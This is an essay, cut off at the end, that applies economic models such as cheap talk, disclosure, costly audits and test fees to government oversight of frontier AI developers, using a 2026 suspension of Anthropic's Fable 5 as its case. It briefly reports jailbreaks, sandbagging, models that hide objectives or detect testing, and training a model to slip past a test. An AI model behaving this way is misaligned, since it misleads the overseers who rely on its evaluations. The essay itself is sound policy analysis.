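# Government oversight of frontier AI developers when regulators cannot verify safety claims

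## Why governments struggle to check what AI developers claim

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments write rules for these companies, buy their products, fund some of their research and can order a model off the market. In most of these dealings, officials act on what the developer says about its own model, and the developer knows far more about that model than they do.

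A US government order of June 2026 shows how hard it is to check developers' claims. Anthropic had released a model called Fable 5 and claimed that its safeguards greatly reduced the chance of anyone misusing it for cyberattacks. On 12 June the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern, but that the company understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which had found a few minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models could find the same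 flaws without a jailbreak. It added that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests frontier models), private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a jailbreak that broadly unlocked cyber capabilities.

An official therefore had to make a decision based on a claim and a demonstration that seemed to contradict it. The account above comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to make the jailbreak look minor. Without specialist help, an official probably could not have told whether it was. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce. Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US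 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Claims and verification

A capability claim is a statement that a model can or cannot do a specified task, such as "this model finds no flaws that older models miss". A safety claim is a statement that a model, or the way its developer runs it, will not cause a specified harm above a specified level. Anthropic's statement about its safeguards was a loose safety claim, because "greatly reduce" sets no level. Verification means establishing whether a claim is true using evidence that does not depend on the claimant's word.

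Most of what governments want to know about dangerous models is what they cannot or will not do. Such claims are much harder to verify than claims that a model can do something, because one successful demonstration proves a capability, while any number of failed attempts leaves open the possibility that an untried one would succeed. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) draw roughly this distinction in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They accept that tests of a model's outputs are enough to show that a capability is present, or to bound the model's bias, but deny that such tests can show the absence of deception or hidden objectives.

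Two gaps keep an overseer (a regulator or government buyer who must act on a developer's claim) from verifying that claim. The first is an information gap, where the overseer lacks facts that the developer has. The second is an expertise gap, where the overseer couldn't interpret those facts even if it had them. Suppose a law had forced Anthropic to hand over every transcript from those thousands of hours of testing. That would close the information gap. An official might then read that a tester coaxed the model into finding four flaws in server software. Whether that is alarming depends on whether a weaker model finds them as easily, and on whether the same trick would expose a flaw that nobody yet knows about. The official can't settle either question from the transcripts, and without the expertise to know that these questions matter, won't think to ask for the comparison needed to settle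 them.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) argues that disclosure laws are popular partly because an agency can demand everything "relevant" without understanding the technology. Finding the misstatements and omissions, however, takes auditors or whistleblowers. The paper gives the example of a 2020 executive order that told US federal agencies to publish inventories of their own AI uses. At most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so, and the border agency at first declined to classify its facial scanning as AI. Disclosure works better in the securities market, where analysts translate company filings into prices and shareholders with money at stake sue over false filings. Frontier AI has few such intermediaries so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) objects to relying on public transparency because many of the key details are confidential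 and interpreting them takes expert judgement.

### Four reasons a claim resists checking

Lack of access is the first obstacle, because a regulator cannot examine a model it doesn't know about. Developers run some models only inside the company, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to learn which of these exist, what they can do or how staff use them. To show that a law covers a company, a regulator needs facts about the company's computing power and its models' capabilities, but it can compel the company to disclose them only after showing that the law applies. A duty to register would solve this problem, but California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, doesn't include one.

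Even for models on public sale, the degree of access varies. Seth and Sankarapu rank five levels: querying the model, reading its documentation, partial access to its internals, full access, and access embedded in the state. For each legal instrument, they compare the level of access that its accepted evidence presumes with the level that independent evaluators can routinely obtain, and they call any shortfall the audit gap. Each of the seven instruments they examined closely had a gap for at least one of its claims, and SB 53 did worst. They acknowledge that assigning the levels takes judgement, so the ranking is best read as an informed opinion about where the gaps lie.

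Of the reasons governments struggle to check developers' claims, a lack of skilled staff is the one that money could most obviously fix. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than one in a hundred new AI PhDs in 2022 went into public service. The US testing body, CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), is part of the Commerce Department. It had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

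Even skilled people with full access would have no agreed test to apply. Anthropic and the government could disagree about how serious the same jailbreak was because they had no common severity scale, and Anthropic called for a shared standard in *Redeploying Fable 5* when it restored the model. In August the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House disclosed neither the document nor the metrics, so outsiders could not tell what a pass would mean.

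Existing tests have known faults. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, lists several. Models can pass some benchmarks by using shortcuts, some safeguards fail when a user rephrases a harmful request in the past tense, and some models underperform in evaluations, which is known as sandbagging.

Finally, the harm may be too rare or too delayed to observe. Suppose an overseer thinks a model is equally likely to have a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. The probability of a year without one is 99 per cent at the higher risk and 99.9 per cent at the lower. After such a year, the overseer should be only 50.2 per cent confident that the risk is the lower one. By then the developer has probably replaced the model.

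### What the developer does with its advantage

An overseer's ignorance would matter less if it had no effect on how developers behave. Economists distinguish two effects.

Moral hazard arises when a party takes less care because nobody can observe its effort. For example, a developer might promise a regulator that staff will review suspicious accounts within a day. Reviewers are expensive, and an outsider can't tell a closely watched service from a neglected one until someone attacks it. The company might then move half the reviewers to other work before a big launch, though its promise may have been sincere at the time. Competition adds to the temptation because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, while much of the harm from a failure would fall on third parties.

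Adverse selection does harm before a deal is made, while the buyer is choosing. Sellers of worse products come forward because the buyer cannot tell their products from better ones. The standard illustration is George Akerlof's used-car market, where only the sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons"); *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) recounts the argument. The same logic applies when a government agency shops for an AI system that resists misuse. In a hypothetical case, a well-protected system is worth $100,000 to the agency and costs its vendor $80,000 to supply, while a poorly protected one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. If the agency cannot tell them apart and a share *s* of the offers are poor, an average offer is worth 100 − 60*s* thousand dollars to it, or $70,000 when half are poor. Vendors of well-protected systems can't supply at that price, so they leave, and the agency ends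 up choosing among poorly protected ones. They stay only if *s* is at most one third.

Benchmark scores do not necessarily help a buyer tell good AI systems from bad ones. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) studied people choosing whether to rely on AI systems of hidden quality, and it gave some of the low-quality systems the same high accuracy in external tests as the good ones. The paper argues that full disclosure would solve the problem, and that even a simple badge would help if low ratings reliably identified the low-quality systems. Both remedies assume that someone trustworthy can determine a system's quality and that the buyer understands the result.

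How serious this problem is depends on when, if ever, the buyer can judge the quality of what it bought. A buyer can check the size of a desk before purchase, but can judge a restaurant meal only after eating it. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. After a car repair, for example, the car runs, but the owner never learns whether it needed the new part.

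Buyers can mostly judge a coding assistant by using it. An agency can try it on its own software for a month and see whether the programs work, though hidden security flaws in the code may take longer to find.

A working cyber safeguard is close to a credence good, one whose quality is hard to judge even after use, for anyone who cannot competently attack it themselves. A conspicuous failure shows the buyer that the safeguard was weak, but the absence of one is little evidence that it works. The safeguard may have held, no capable attacker may have tried, or one may have succeeded without being noticed.

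A claim of "no hidden objectives" is a credence good in the full sense, at least for a buyer who sees only what the model does, because a model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one (Seth and Sankarapu). Examining a model's internal activity may eventually help. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which simple detectors that read this activity caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But independent evaluators rarely get the access this requires, and a detector that works on deception staged by researchers may miss kinds that nobody thought to stage.

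Markets for credence goods can still work under some rules. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports experiments in which AI agents played both the experts and their customers. In one-off dealings, the market functioned only when experts were liable for bad service. Human participants traded fairly often even without liability, apparently because some people are honest even when cheating would earn them more. A regulator would be unwise to rely on such honesty from a company under competitive pressure. However, a one-off game is also a poor model of oversight, because a developer has to deal with the same government repeatedly.

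### Actors and levers

Five kinds of actor appear in nearly every oversight arrangement.

- The developer builds and runs the model and makes the claims about it.
- The regulator sets requirements and can punish a company for breaking them.
- The government buyer decides whether to pay for a model. It can walk away on a mere doubt, where a regulator usually has to justify an order.
- The third-party auditor, an organisation outside both developer and government, checks the developer's claims, ideally with access to confidential material.
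- The public testing institute, such as UK AISI or CAISSI, examines models on the government's behalf, so far mostly by agreement with the developers.

Between them, the public bodies have three tools. Testing produces evidence about the developer's claim. Sanctions (fines, liability for damage, orders to withdraw a model) penalise false claims. Money, through contracts, grants and staged payments, changes what the developer gains from making true ones. Testing requires the most expertise. When a fine or withheld payment depends on an event anyone can recognise, such as a publicly confirmed breach, it works even if the overseer doesn't understand the model. Such penalties do little about harms that are too rare to show up while the contract or the company lasts.

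### Other regulators also know less than the firms they oversee

A sceptic can fairly object that regulators in other industries face the same problem. No medicines agency knows a drug as well as the company that developed it, and aviation authorities and bank supervisors rely heavily on the engineers and risk models of the firms they supervise, yet people still take medicines and fly. ABC News describes how the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and publishes the results. The agency doesn't need to know how to design a car, because its test results track the injuries it wants to prevent.

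Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They still think regulators are better able to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate than to write detailed rules for them, so they recommend starting with broad principles, close supervision and a rapid build-up of regulatory capacity. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours a "trust but verify" approach and discusses aviation's incident-reporting system, including the immunity it offers.

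Much of this carries over to AI. A government can put the burden of proof on the company, as medicines agencies do. It can also penalise false statements, require reports of accidents and near misses, and inspect how a firm makes its safety decisions. None of these measures requires the government to understand a model better than its developer does.

Methods for checking safety claims in other industries carry over badly to AI for three reasons. First, Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years. A drug remains the same molecule for decades, so a good trial stays informative, whereas a careful evaluation of one model may be a poor guide to the model that replaces it a few months later. Second, AI has few mature standards. Established safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds,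 but computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a specified harmful behaviour. Third, nobody can determine from a model's design how it will behave. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a main reason for treating frontier models as a distinct regulatory problem, since dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape notice.

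That last difference separates AI from aircraft more sharply than from medicines, because chemists cannot deduce all of a drug's effects from its structure either. This is why agencies insist on drug trials. Medicines are therefore the sceptic's best comparison, and it supports requiring developers to produce evidence from structured tests before release. The comparison is weaker when the trial has to resemble ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, whereas a drug cannot detect that it is in a trial.

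## What an overseer can learn from an expert with a stake in the answer

An official who cannot check a developer's claim can still question the developer. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much an official can learn from an expert who knows more and wants a particular decision. The official can learn something if the two sides want roughly the same outcome, or if the expert can prove the claims. Neither condition holds reliably for frontier AI, though some kinds of claim meet them better than others.

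### Who decides in practice

Even when the law lets an agency block a model, someone else may make the decision in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose.

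In a principal-agent model of authority, the principal (here, the overseer) and the agent (the developer) can each put effort into investigating the available projects. A principal who learns the facts picks the project it likes best. One who doesn't learn them approves the agent's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out worse and the agent's interests overlap with its own. Suppose an agency works out the consequences of a release plan one time in ten, and the developer nine times in ten. The agency formally decides every case, but in practice it decides only 10 per cent. The developer decides 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), and in the remaining 9 per cent nobody knows enough to act.

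Overload and urgency both shift real authority towards the agent. A principal with many agents to supervise learns less about each. When a product will soon be obsolete, investigating it takes up much of its useful life, so the principal investigates briefly or not at all. A two-month review takes less than 2 per cent of the life of a drug that sells for ten years, but a third of the life of a model replaced after six months. Aghion and Tirole also suggest, without modelling it, that an agent with a project the principal would dislike may gain by proposing it late. An overseer should therefore probably be more suspicious of a safety report that arrives days before a launch than of one that arrives months before.

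Dividing the decision among several agencies can help or hurt oversight. If each has a veto, the project is more likely to be blocked, and each agency may have more reason to inform itself. If they decide as a group, the agent may be able to play them off against each other.

Closer supervision also has a drawback in this model. An agent who expects the principal to overrule it has less reason to investigate and may have less reason to be candid. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from its superior's does better by withholding information that would help the superior investigate. An agent whom nobody can overrule has no such motive, although they doubt that this would hold in richer models. This finding gives some support to having a testing institute that cannot block a release, since developers may tell it things they would not tell a regulator. But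 if the institute passes everything on to the regulator, developers have little reason to be more open with it.

The first premise that fails for AI is that a project is never worse for the principal than no project, even if the principal wouldn't have chosen it. An ignorant principal always approves because of this premise. But releasing an AI model can be far worse than not releasing it. Suppose a release brings the public $1 billion in benefits if all goes well and costs $50 billion if it contributes to a catastrophe. Approval then makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. An overseer who can't tell whether the probability is 0.1 or 10 per cent could reasonably refuse.

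The power to refuse restores some of the force of formal authority. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would harm the principal, and show that an uninformed principal can then withhold approval until the agent has ruled that project out. This works only when the information is "hard", meaning that the principal can verify it as soon as they receive it. The order against Fable 5 shows that a government can refuse first and ask for evidence afterwards. It is less clear whether the restrictions ended because Anthropic had ruled out the feared harm or because the drawbacks of keeping them had grown too great.

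It is also hard to measure how much real authority an agency has. Counting how often it overrules developers could mislead, because developers may not propose launches that they expect it to block. An agency that has never stopped a launch could therefore have a great deal of influence or none.

### Statements that nobody can check

Many of the safety claims an overseer receives are bare assurances, such as "we are confident that the safeguards will hold". *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation. In the model, a sender who knows the truth sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk when sending them has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot verify them.

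In the standard example, a model's true safety level, θ, lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The overseer chooses how widely the model may be released, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (without restriction), and wants the decision to equal θ. The developer wants it to equal θ + *b*, where *b* measures its bias towards wider release. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the decision and the one it wants.

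Precise honest reports cannot last here. If the overseer believed every number, a developer with θ = 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6. An overseer who learned to subtract 0.1 would only prompt the developer to add 0.2. What can last is a vaguer statement. Suppose the developer says "low" when θ is below some split *x* and "high" when it is above. The split follows in three steps:

1. On hearing "low", the overseer knows only that θ lies between 0 and *x*, so it chooses the midpoint, *x*/2. On hearing "high", it chooses (1 + *x*)/2.
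2. A developer whose θ is exactly *x* must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise developers just to one side of the split would switch.
3. That developer's ideal decision, *x* + *b*, therefore lies halfway between the overseer's two responses, so *x* + *b* = (1 + 2*x*)/4, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the split is at 0.3. The overseer chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", and a developer at the split has an ideal of 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. "High" covers 70 per cent of the possible safety levels and "low" covers 30 per cent, so the overseer learns more precisely how safe the model is from an admission of weakness than from a reassurance. The split falls to zero at a bias of 0.25, and at that bias or above the developer's statements carry no information.

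For more than two messages to be credible, the bias must be smaller. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of game theory lecture slides, shows that successive intervals in this example must differ in length by 4*b*. Here each must be longer than the one below it, so three intervals have lengths *L*, *L* + 4*b* and *L* + 8*b*. Because these add up to 1, *L* = 1/3 − 4*b*, which is positive only if *b* is below 1/12, or about 0.083. A developer with a bias of 0.1 is therefore slightly too biased for a third message to be credible. Even when informative messages are possible, they aren't guaranteed, because a developer has no reason to say anything meaningful to an overseer who ignores every message.

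With no information, the overseer would choose 0.5 and suffer an average loss of 0.083. With the two messages available at a bias of 0.1, the average loss falls to 0.031. If the overseer let the developer decide, every decision would be at most 0.1 too permissive, and the average loss would be just under 0.01. In this example, an overseer does better to let the developer decide than to ask for advice and decide for itself.

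Few people would draw that conclusion about dangerous models, because it assumes that errors in either direction are equally bad. If excessive permissiveness is more than about 35 times as bad as an equal degree of excessive strictness, the overseer would do better to forbid every release than to let the developer decide. The case for deference therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome is, which is often the point in dispute.

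The developer also loses from not being believed. Before it learns θ, its expected loss is 0.041 with the two vague messages, but would be 0.01 if it could commit to complete honesty. It can't, because it will want to exaggerate once it knows θ. An honest company therefore has a selfish reason to want claims that outsiders can check.

For frontier AI, the first assumption that fails is that the overseer knows the size of the bias. Suppose the overseer believes that *b* is 0.1 when pressure to launch has raised it to 0.3. It still responds to "high" with 0.65, but the developer now says "high" whenever θ exceeds 0.1. The average safety level when the developer says "high" is therefore 0.55, so the overseer's response is too permissive by 0.1 on average. A developer's bias probably grows when a rival is about to release a better model, and an official outside the company would struggle to estimate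 by how much.

Crawford and Sobel also assume that the sender knows the truth. No developer knows its model's θ. Even a developer whose interests exactly matched the public's could mislead an overseer through overconfidence. Better incentives might make the developer test more carefully, but they would not directly correct its overconfidence.

### When silence is bad news

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory of direct communication into cheap talk and models in which the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie, because the other side can verify its claims. The results from the second group are much more encouraging for an overseer.

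*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say nothing, but any label must be true. A buyer can therefore take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer can conclude that an unlabelled box is empty.

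Suppose every developer has a verifiable score for its model's resistance to misuse, spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the overseer at first assumes that silent developers are average. Developers scoring above 50 then publish. The average among those still silent drops to 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. This repeats until only a developer scoring zero has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman facing a buyer and suggests that it could apply to a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator.

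For unravelling to work, the overseer only has to assume the worst about anything the expert leaves out. Competition isn't necessary, since Grossman shows that a monopolist also ends up disclosing everything. On these premises, a law against lying is enough, without a law that forces disclosure.

However, the premises are hard to meet. Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the facts about the product. This premise will probably fail first for AI, because an overseer usually doesn't know which tests a developer has run.

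Suppose half of all developers have run the misuse test, and whether a developer ran it has nothing to do with how safe its model is. Suppose also that an untested developer cannot prove that it never ran the test. A silent developer may then be hiding a bad score or may have no score. If the overseer treats silence as a score of *t*, developers with scores below *t* will stay silent. For the overseer's estimate to be right, *t* must equal the average among all silent developers, tested or not, which is about 41. So 41 per cent of the developers that ran the test can hide their results, and the overseer gives each of them a better rating than it deserves, even though it reasons correctly. If 90 per cent have run the test, the threshold falls to 24. Once everyone has run it and the overseer knows this, the threshold reaches zero and unravelling is complete. Requiring the test is therefore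 much more useful than a general invitation to share results.

A different difficulty arises when there is more evidence than an overseer can read. Milgrom shows that when a buyer can absorb only *k* of a seller's *N* pieces of data, the seller can end up reporting the *k* most favourable. Suppose a developer has run 20 independent campaigns to break its safeguards, and an overseer has time to read five reports. If weak safeguards survive each campaign with probability one half, the developer has a 99.4 per cent chance of having at least five reports of campaigns that the safeguards survived. Five such reports chosen by the developer are therefore almost no evidence that the safeguards are strong.

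If the overseer picks the five campaigns at random, all five reports will be clean about 3 per cent of the time when the safeguards are weak, and 59 per cent of the time when the safeguards survive each campaign with probability 0.9. Picking at random takes no technical skill, but the overseer needs a complete list of the campaigns, including those that embarrassed the developer, and someone who can recognise a clean report.

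An overseer may lack the expertise to check an expert's claims. Grossman restricts his result to claims that are easy to communicate and verify. He gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to research on ulcers. Explaining that contribution might mean putting the patient through four years of medical training. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is easy to understand but almost impossible to check.

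A developer is often in the doctor's position. If nobody at an agency can follow the developer's 300 pages of evaluation results, the agency has to base its decision on the claim in the two-page summary that the risk is low, which is again cheap talk.

Treating unproved claims as false works well if good developers can prove theirs, but not if the agency can't understand the proof. The agency then refuses safe and unsafe models alike. It may do better to ask for evidence it can judge, such as a demonstration or a comparison with a model already on sale, even if this leaves out some of what the developer knows.

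Grossman offers another solution for products whose quality is too costly to describe or verify. The seller can guarantee the product against breakdowns that anyone can see, and a seller who offers less than full cover reveals its doubts. Such guarantees do little about rare or delayed harms.

Unravelling also depends on everyone agreeing which news is good. A high score for finding software flaws attracts customers but worries regulators, so a developer may advertise this capability to buyers while playing it down to officials. An overseer with few technical staff can still compare the two accounts and spot contradictions without running any tests, though this helps only with capabilities worth advertising.

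### Checking some claims and accepting others

In practice, an overseer can often pay to check some claims but not all of them, whereas the cases so far assumed that checking was either free or impossible. Robert Townsend's 1979 paper analyzes this problem, which economists call costly state verification. A borrower knows what a project has earned, and a lender can find out only by paying for an audit. Under the best contract in his basic model, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender audits only when the borrower says it cannot pay. Auditing a borrower that pays in full would waste money, because that borrower has nothing to gain by pretending to be richer than it is.

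An AI regulator could require expensive safeguards for models in a high-hazard class and lighter ones for the rest. No developer gains from falsely placing its own model in the high-hazard class, so the regulator can accept those reports unchecked and spend its whole budget checking claims of low hazard. If 8 of 20 developers claim low hazard, it has to check only 8 claims. If 19 do, selective checking saves almost nothing, so the approach works best when few developers seek the lighter treatment.

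Depending on the penalty, the regulator may not need to check every claim of low hazard. Suppose a false claim saves the developer $20 million in safeguards, but a developer caught making one must install the safeguards anyway and pay an $80 million fine. Lying no longer pays once the chance of detection reaches one in five. If a check always uncovers the truth, the regulator needs to check only a fifth of the claims, chosen at random. If a check detects one false claim in four, the regulator must check four fifths of them. If it detects only one in ten, the fine is too small to deter lying even if the regulator checks every claim.

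This arithmetic assumes that a check reveals the truth, which is the first premise to fail for AI. A check may not reveal a hidden capability or a rare failure. Aghion and Tirole note that models of this kind also assume both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with tax evasion or embezzlement. When that holds, more checking reliably improves behaviour. "Low hazard" has no such settled meaning, as the disagreement over the severity of the Fable 5 jailbreak showed.

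Costly checking is better suited to narrower factual questions, such as whether the company ran the test it described, how much computing power it used for training, and whether the promised reviewers were at work during launch week. An ordinary auditor with access to company records could answer much of this. The answers show whether the developer's account of its own conduct is reliable, but they don't establish that a model is safe.

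### Consulting several interested experts

An overseer who can't judge one expert's advice might ask another, but whether this helps depends on what the second expert wants. *A model of expertise* (Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, 2001) extends the cheap talk problem to a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. In their model, consulting both is never beneficial when the experts are biased in the same direction, but always is when their biases are opposed.

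Suppose one adviser wants a model released a little more widely than the overseer would choose, and another wants it released much more widely. If the first exaggerates the model's safety, the second has no reason to object. An adviser who wanted a narrower release would have a reason to object, and the first adviser would know it. Even when the advisers are opposed, one statement from each doesn't reveal the whole truth, but a longer debate with rebuttals can.

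If a developer, its investors and its main suppliers all profit from an early launch, a government learns little more from consulting the whole group than it could have learned from the least biased member, though it may feel that it has consulted widely.

The theory of opposed experts assumes that both experts know the facts. Lu (2017) examines cheap talk with several senders when the result must hold even if they observe the truth with some error. Full revelation is then impossible, and the most desirable advisers have small and opposite biases. Error matters because advisers who can make honest mistakes may disagree without lying, so an overseer can no longer treat any disagreement as proof that somebody is lying.

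Rival laboratories have expertise that governments lack, and because they compete for customers, their interests are opposed on some questions. For example, a rival gains if the overseer decides that a competitor's new model is too dangerous to sell. But rivals may share an interest in light rules, so their agreement that developers don't need longer tests before release would be weak evidence. A large company, however, might prefer strict rules if smaller competitors could not afford to comply.

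The two kinds of question are hard to keep apart, because a ruling against one company can become a standard for the rest. Suppose a rival would gain $30 million from a delay to a competitor's model, but would lose $50 million if the overseer then applied the same test to its own. It would expect to gain overall only if it thought the chance of this was below 60 per cent. The risk is realistic. Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 during the standoff over Fable 5, so a rival that had helped to make the case against Anthropic might have had the same case made against it.

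An overseer therefore can't be sure which way a rival leans. A rival also can't see a competitor's internal tests or unreleased models, which is the first problem with assuming two equally informed experts. Rivals are probably most useful on narrow questions about public systems. For example, a competitor could test Anthropic's claim that other public models find the same flaws, and the overseer could ask to see the attempts instead of relying on an opinion about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

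An overseer can pay for an opponent where no natural one exists. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organisation that can reward people only according to the decision that follows may get more information from two partisans than from one neutral investigator. In a simple case, an agency will keep a model under restricted release unless it finds evidence for wider release or for a ban. Searching for each kind of evidence costs $1 million and has a 40 per cent chance of success. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the restrictions stay.

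Suppose the agency pays a single investigator only when the decision changes. The investigator has a 40 per cent chance of earning the reward with one search and a 48 per cent chance with both, since success in both leaves the decision unchanged. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the reward must be at least $12.5 million to make it worthwhile. The investigator would also be tempted to hide one finding whenever both searches succeeded. If the agency instead assigns each search to a separate advocate, who is rewarded only if that advocate's side prevails, each has a 24 per cent chance of winning, and a reward of about $4.2 million is enough. The agency's expected payments fall from $6 million to $2 million.

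Partisanship is useful to an overseer because it gives each side a reason to look for the evidence that supports it. In ordinary oversight, the developer already pays to make the case for release, but no well-funded party gains from showing that the model is dangerous.

Relying on experts with a stake in the answer works only if the overseer can recognise good evidence when they present it. For AI, this condition fails first for the developer's evidence that a model is safe. A critic who gets a model to produce a working attack can demonstrate it, and a fairly simple test may confirm the result. The developer can report only that people tried to produce one and failed, which means little unless those people were skilled, had enough time and access, and stood to gain by succeeding. The overseer can arrange most of these conditions by setting the reward, insisting on access to the model and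 giving the critic enough time. To choose a capable critic, it may need to rely on the critic's record of finding flaws in other models.

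## Tests and stakes that deter developers who doubt their own claims

A developer usually has a better idea than any official of whether its model would pass a serious test. An overseer can use that judgement without knowing what it is, by requiring developers to stake money on the result. A developer that expects to fail then has a reason not to apply.

### Paying to be tested

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) calculates how large the stake has to be. In its opening example, a company knows whether its drug works and the regulator doesn't. The company can pay $10 million for a trial that an ineffective drug passes 5 per cent of the time and an effective one 80 per cent of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion,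 the company gains $40 million on average from the same trial. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of the approved drugs would then be ineffective.

The same reasoning applies to an AI model that needs approval. Let *V* be the value of approval to the developer and *q* the chance that an unsafe model passes the test. A developer that knows its model is unsafe expects to gain *qV* by applying. If it has to pay a fee *F* whatever the result, applying doesn't pay when

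*F* ≥ *qV*.

With *q* = 0.1 and *V* = $20 billion, the fee must be at least $2 billion.

The overseer could instead take a bond, which it returns if the model passes and keeps if the model fails. A developer with an unsafe model loses the bond *B* with probability 1 − *q*, so the condition becomes (1 − *q*)*B* ≥ *qV*. The bond must be at least $2 billion divided by 0.9, or about $2.2 billion, which is more than the fee because a developer with an unsafe model gets the bond back one time in ten. Developers with safe models should still prefer the bond. If a safe model passes 90 per cent of the time, its developer loses $2 billion under the fee but about $220 million on average under the bond, plus the cost of tying up the money.

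A developer with that safe model would pay up to $18 billion to be tested, so the overseer has a wide range of fees to choose from. A workable fee exists whenever safe models pass more often than unsafe ones. Even a poor test, which safe models pass half the time and unsafe ones 30 per cent of the time, would deter developers of unsafe models but not developers of safe ones at any fee between $6 billion and $10 billion. The overseer needs to know how often the test errs, but not why any particular model is safe.

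In drug regulation, the cost of the trials acts as the fee. Bates and colleagues put it at $50 million and consider whether a company could profit by testing a placebo. If the US Food and Drug Administration requires two successful trials, the placebo has a 1 in 1,600 chance of approval, and the company loses money on average even if approval is worth $10 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, the chance rises to about 5 per cent and the company makes an average of $444 million. For an AI model worth $20 billion to its developer, a $50 million test with no further fee would have to pass at most one unsafe model in 400 to keep developers from profiting by submitting unsafe models.

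The overseer may not know *V*, and the developer has a reason to understate it. Bates and colleagues solve this problem by capping what the developer may earn. For the test above, the overseer could let a developer earn up to ten times its fee if its model passes and nothing if it fails. An unsafe model passes one time in ten, so its developer can at best break even on average, however large the market. A developer hoping for $20 billion would choose to pay $2 billion, and one hoping for $1 billion would pay $100 million. In general, the cap is the fee multiplied by an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 when the product is bad. Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator with no idea how common bad applicants are gets the best worst-case result from a scheme that makes bad applications unprofitable. Capping profits would be harder for a general-purpose model than for a drug, because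 a developer can also profit from using the model inside the company.

### Repeated attempts

These figures assume a single attempt. If the overseer allows five free, independent attempts, an unsafe model has about a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9⁵), and the fee has to rise to about $8.2 billion.

| Rule | Chance that an unsafe model passes | Minimum fee | Minimum bond |
|---|---|---|---|
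| One attempt | 10% | $2.0 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Five free attempts, bond lost only if all fail | 41% | $8.2 billion | $13.9 billion |

Charging for every attempt solves the problem more cheaply. If each attempt cost $2 billion, a developer that kept trying until an unsafe model passed would, on average, make ten attempts and spend $20 billion, which is all that approval is worth. Bates and colleagues extend their scheme to trials that run in stages, which the company can stop at any time. They show that a company with a bad product still can't expect to profit if it pays for each stage on these terms.

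Real attempts are rarely independent. If an unsafe model fails because of a fixed flaw that the test always finds, further attempts don't help. If the developer learns from each failure which behaviour the test catches, it can train away that behaviour and leave other unsafe behaviour in place, so its chances of passing may rise faster than in the table. A developer that can reproduce the test in private could also try five versions of a model and submit the one that passed. Charging for official attempts doesn't prevent this, so the overseer has to keep the test questions secret from the developer.

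### Rules that a mixture of bad models can satisfy

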